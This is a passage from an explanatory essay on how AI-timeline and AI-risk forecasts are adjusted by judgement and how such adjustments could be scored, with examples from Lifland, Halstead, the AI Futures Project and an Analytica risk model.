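Publishing the model's result beside the adjusted forecast lets people check later which was closer. Lifland had moved the 2025 model's date to 2030, and in August 2026 he wrote "I'm glad I did" because he thought 2030 by then looked more accurate than the model's date.

Three months later he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a system could presumably also replace programmers, so if that forecast is right, the unadjusted dates of 2027 and 2028 were more accurate than 2030. Lifland was right that the 2025 model contained mistakes, and in July 2025 he moved his forecasts to later dates, partly because of corrections to it. But knowing that a model contains mistakes is not enough to predict which way reality will differ from it.

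One outcome is also weak evidence of whether an adjustment was wise. Under a scoring rule that penalises squared error, Halstead's 60% will receive a penalty of 0.16 if an automated coder arrives by January 2030, and the model's 70% will receive 0.09. If it does not arrive by then, the penalties will be 0.36 and 0.49. The adjustment improves his expected score if the right probability was below 65%, which a single result cannot establish. Finding out whether Halstead makes good adjustments would take many of them.

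The forecasts must also keep the same meaning. In August the group decided to forecast on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its written explanations had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, though some members had been assuming there would be none. If governments do slow AI development, nobody will be able to score the newer forecasts directly. Vague milestones also make forecasts hard to score. Ord notes that even after AI has crossed someone's threshold for general intelligence, that person may struggle to say what year it happened.

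The main weakness is that no model produces the adjustment. Readers can examine how the AI Futures Project's program calculates a date, but they cannot recalculate Lifland's 1.5 years or Halstead's ten percentage points. The weights in the Analytica model are equally matters of judgement.

Making such judgements visible can still help people who disagree. The builders of the Analytica model cite a decades-long dispute among environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Discussing an explicit model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan, which California then made law. However, they were deciding about structures that already existed, so they had more evidence than people estimating the risk of an AI takeover.

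Nobody is likely to find out whether a 3:1 or a 1:1 weight was better for estimating the risk of catastrophe, because humanity would probably survive under either estimate.
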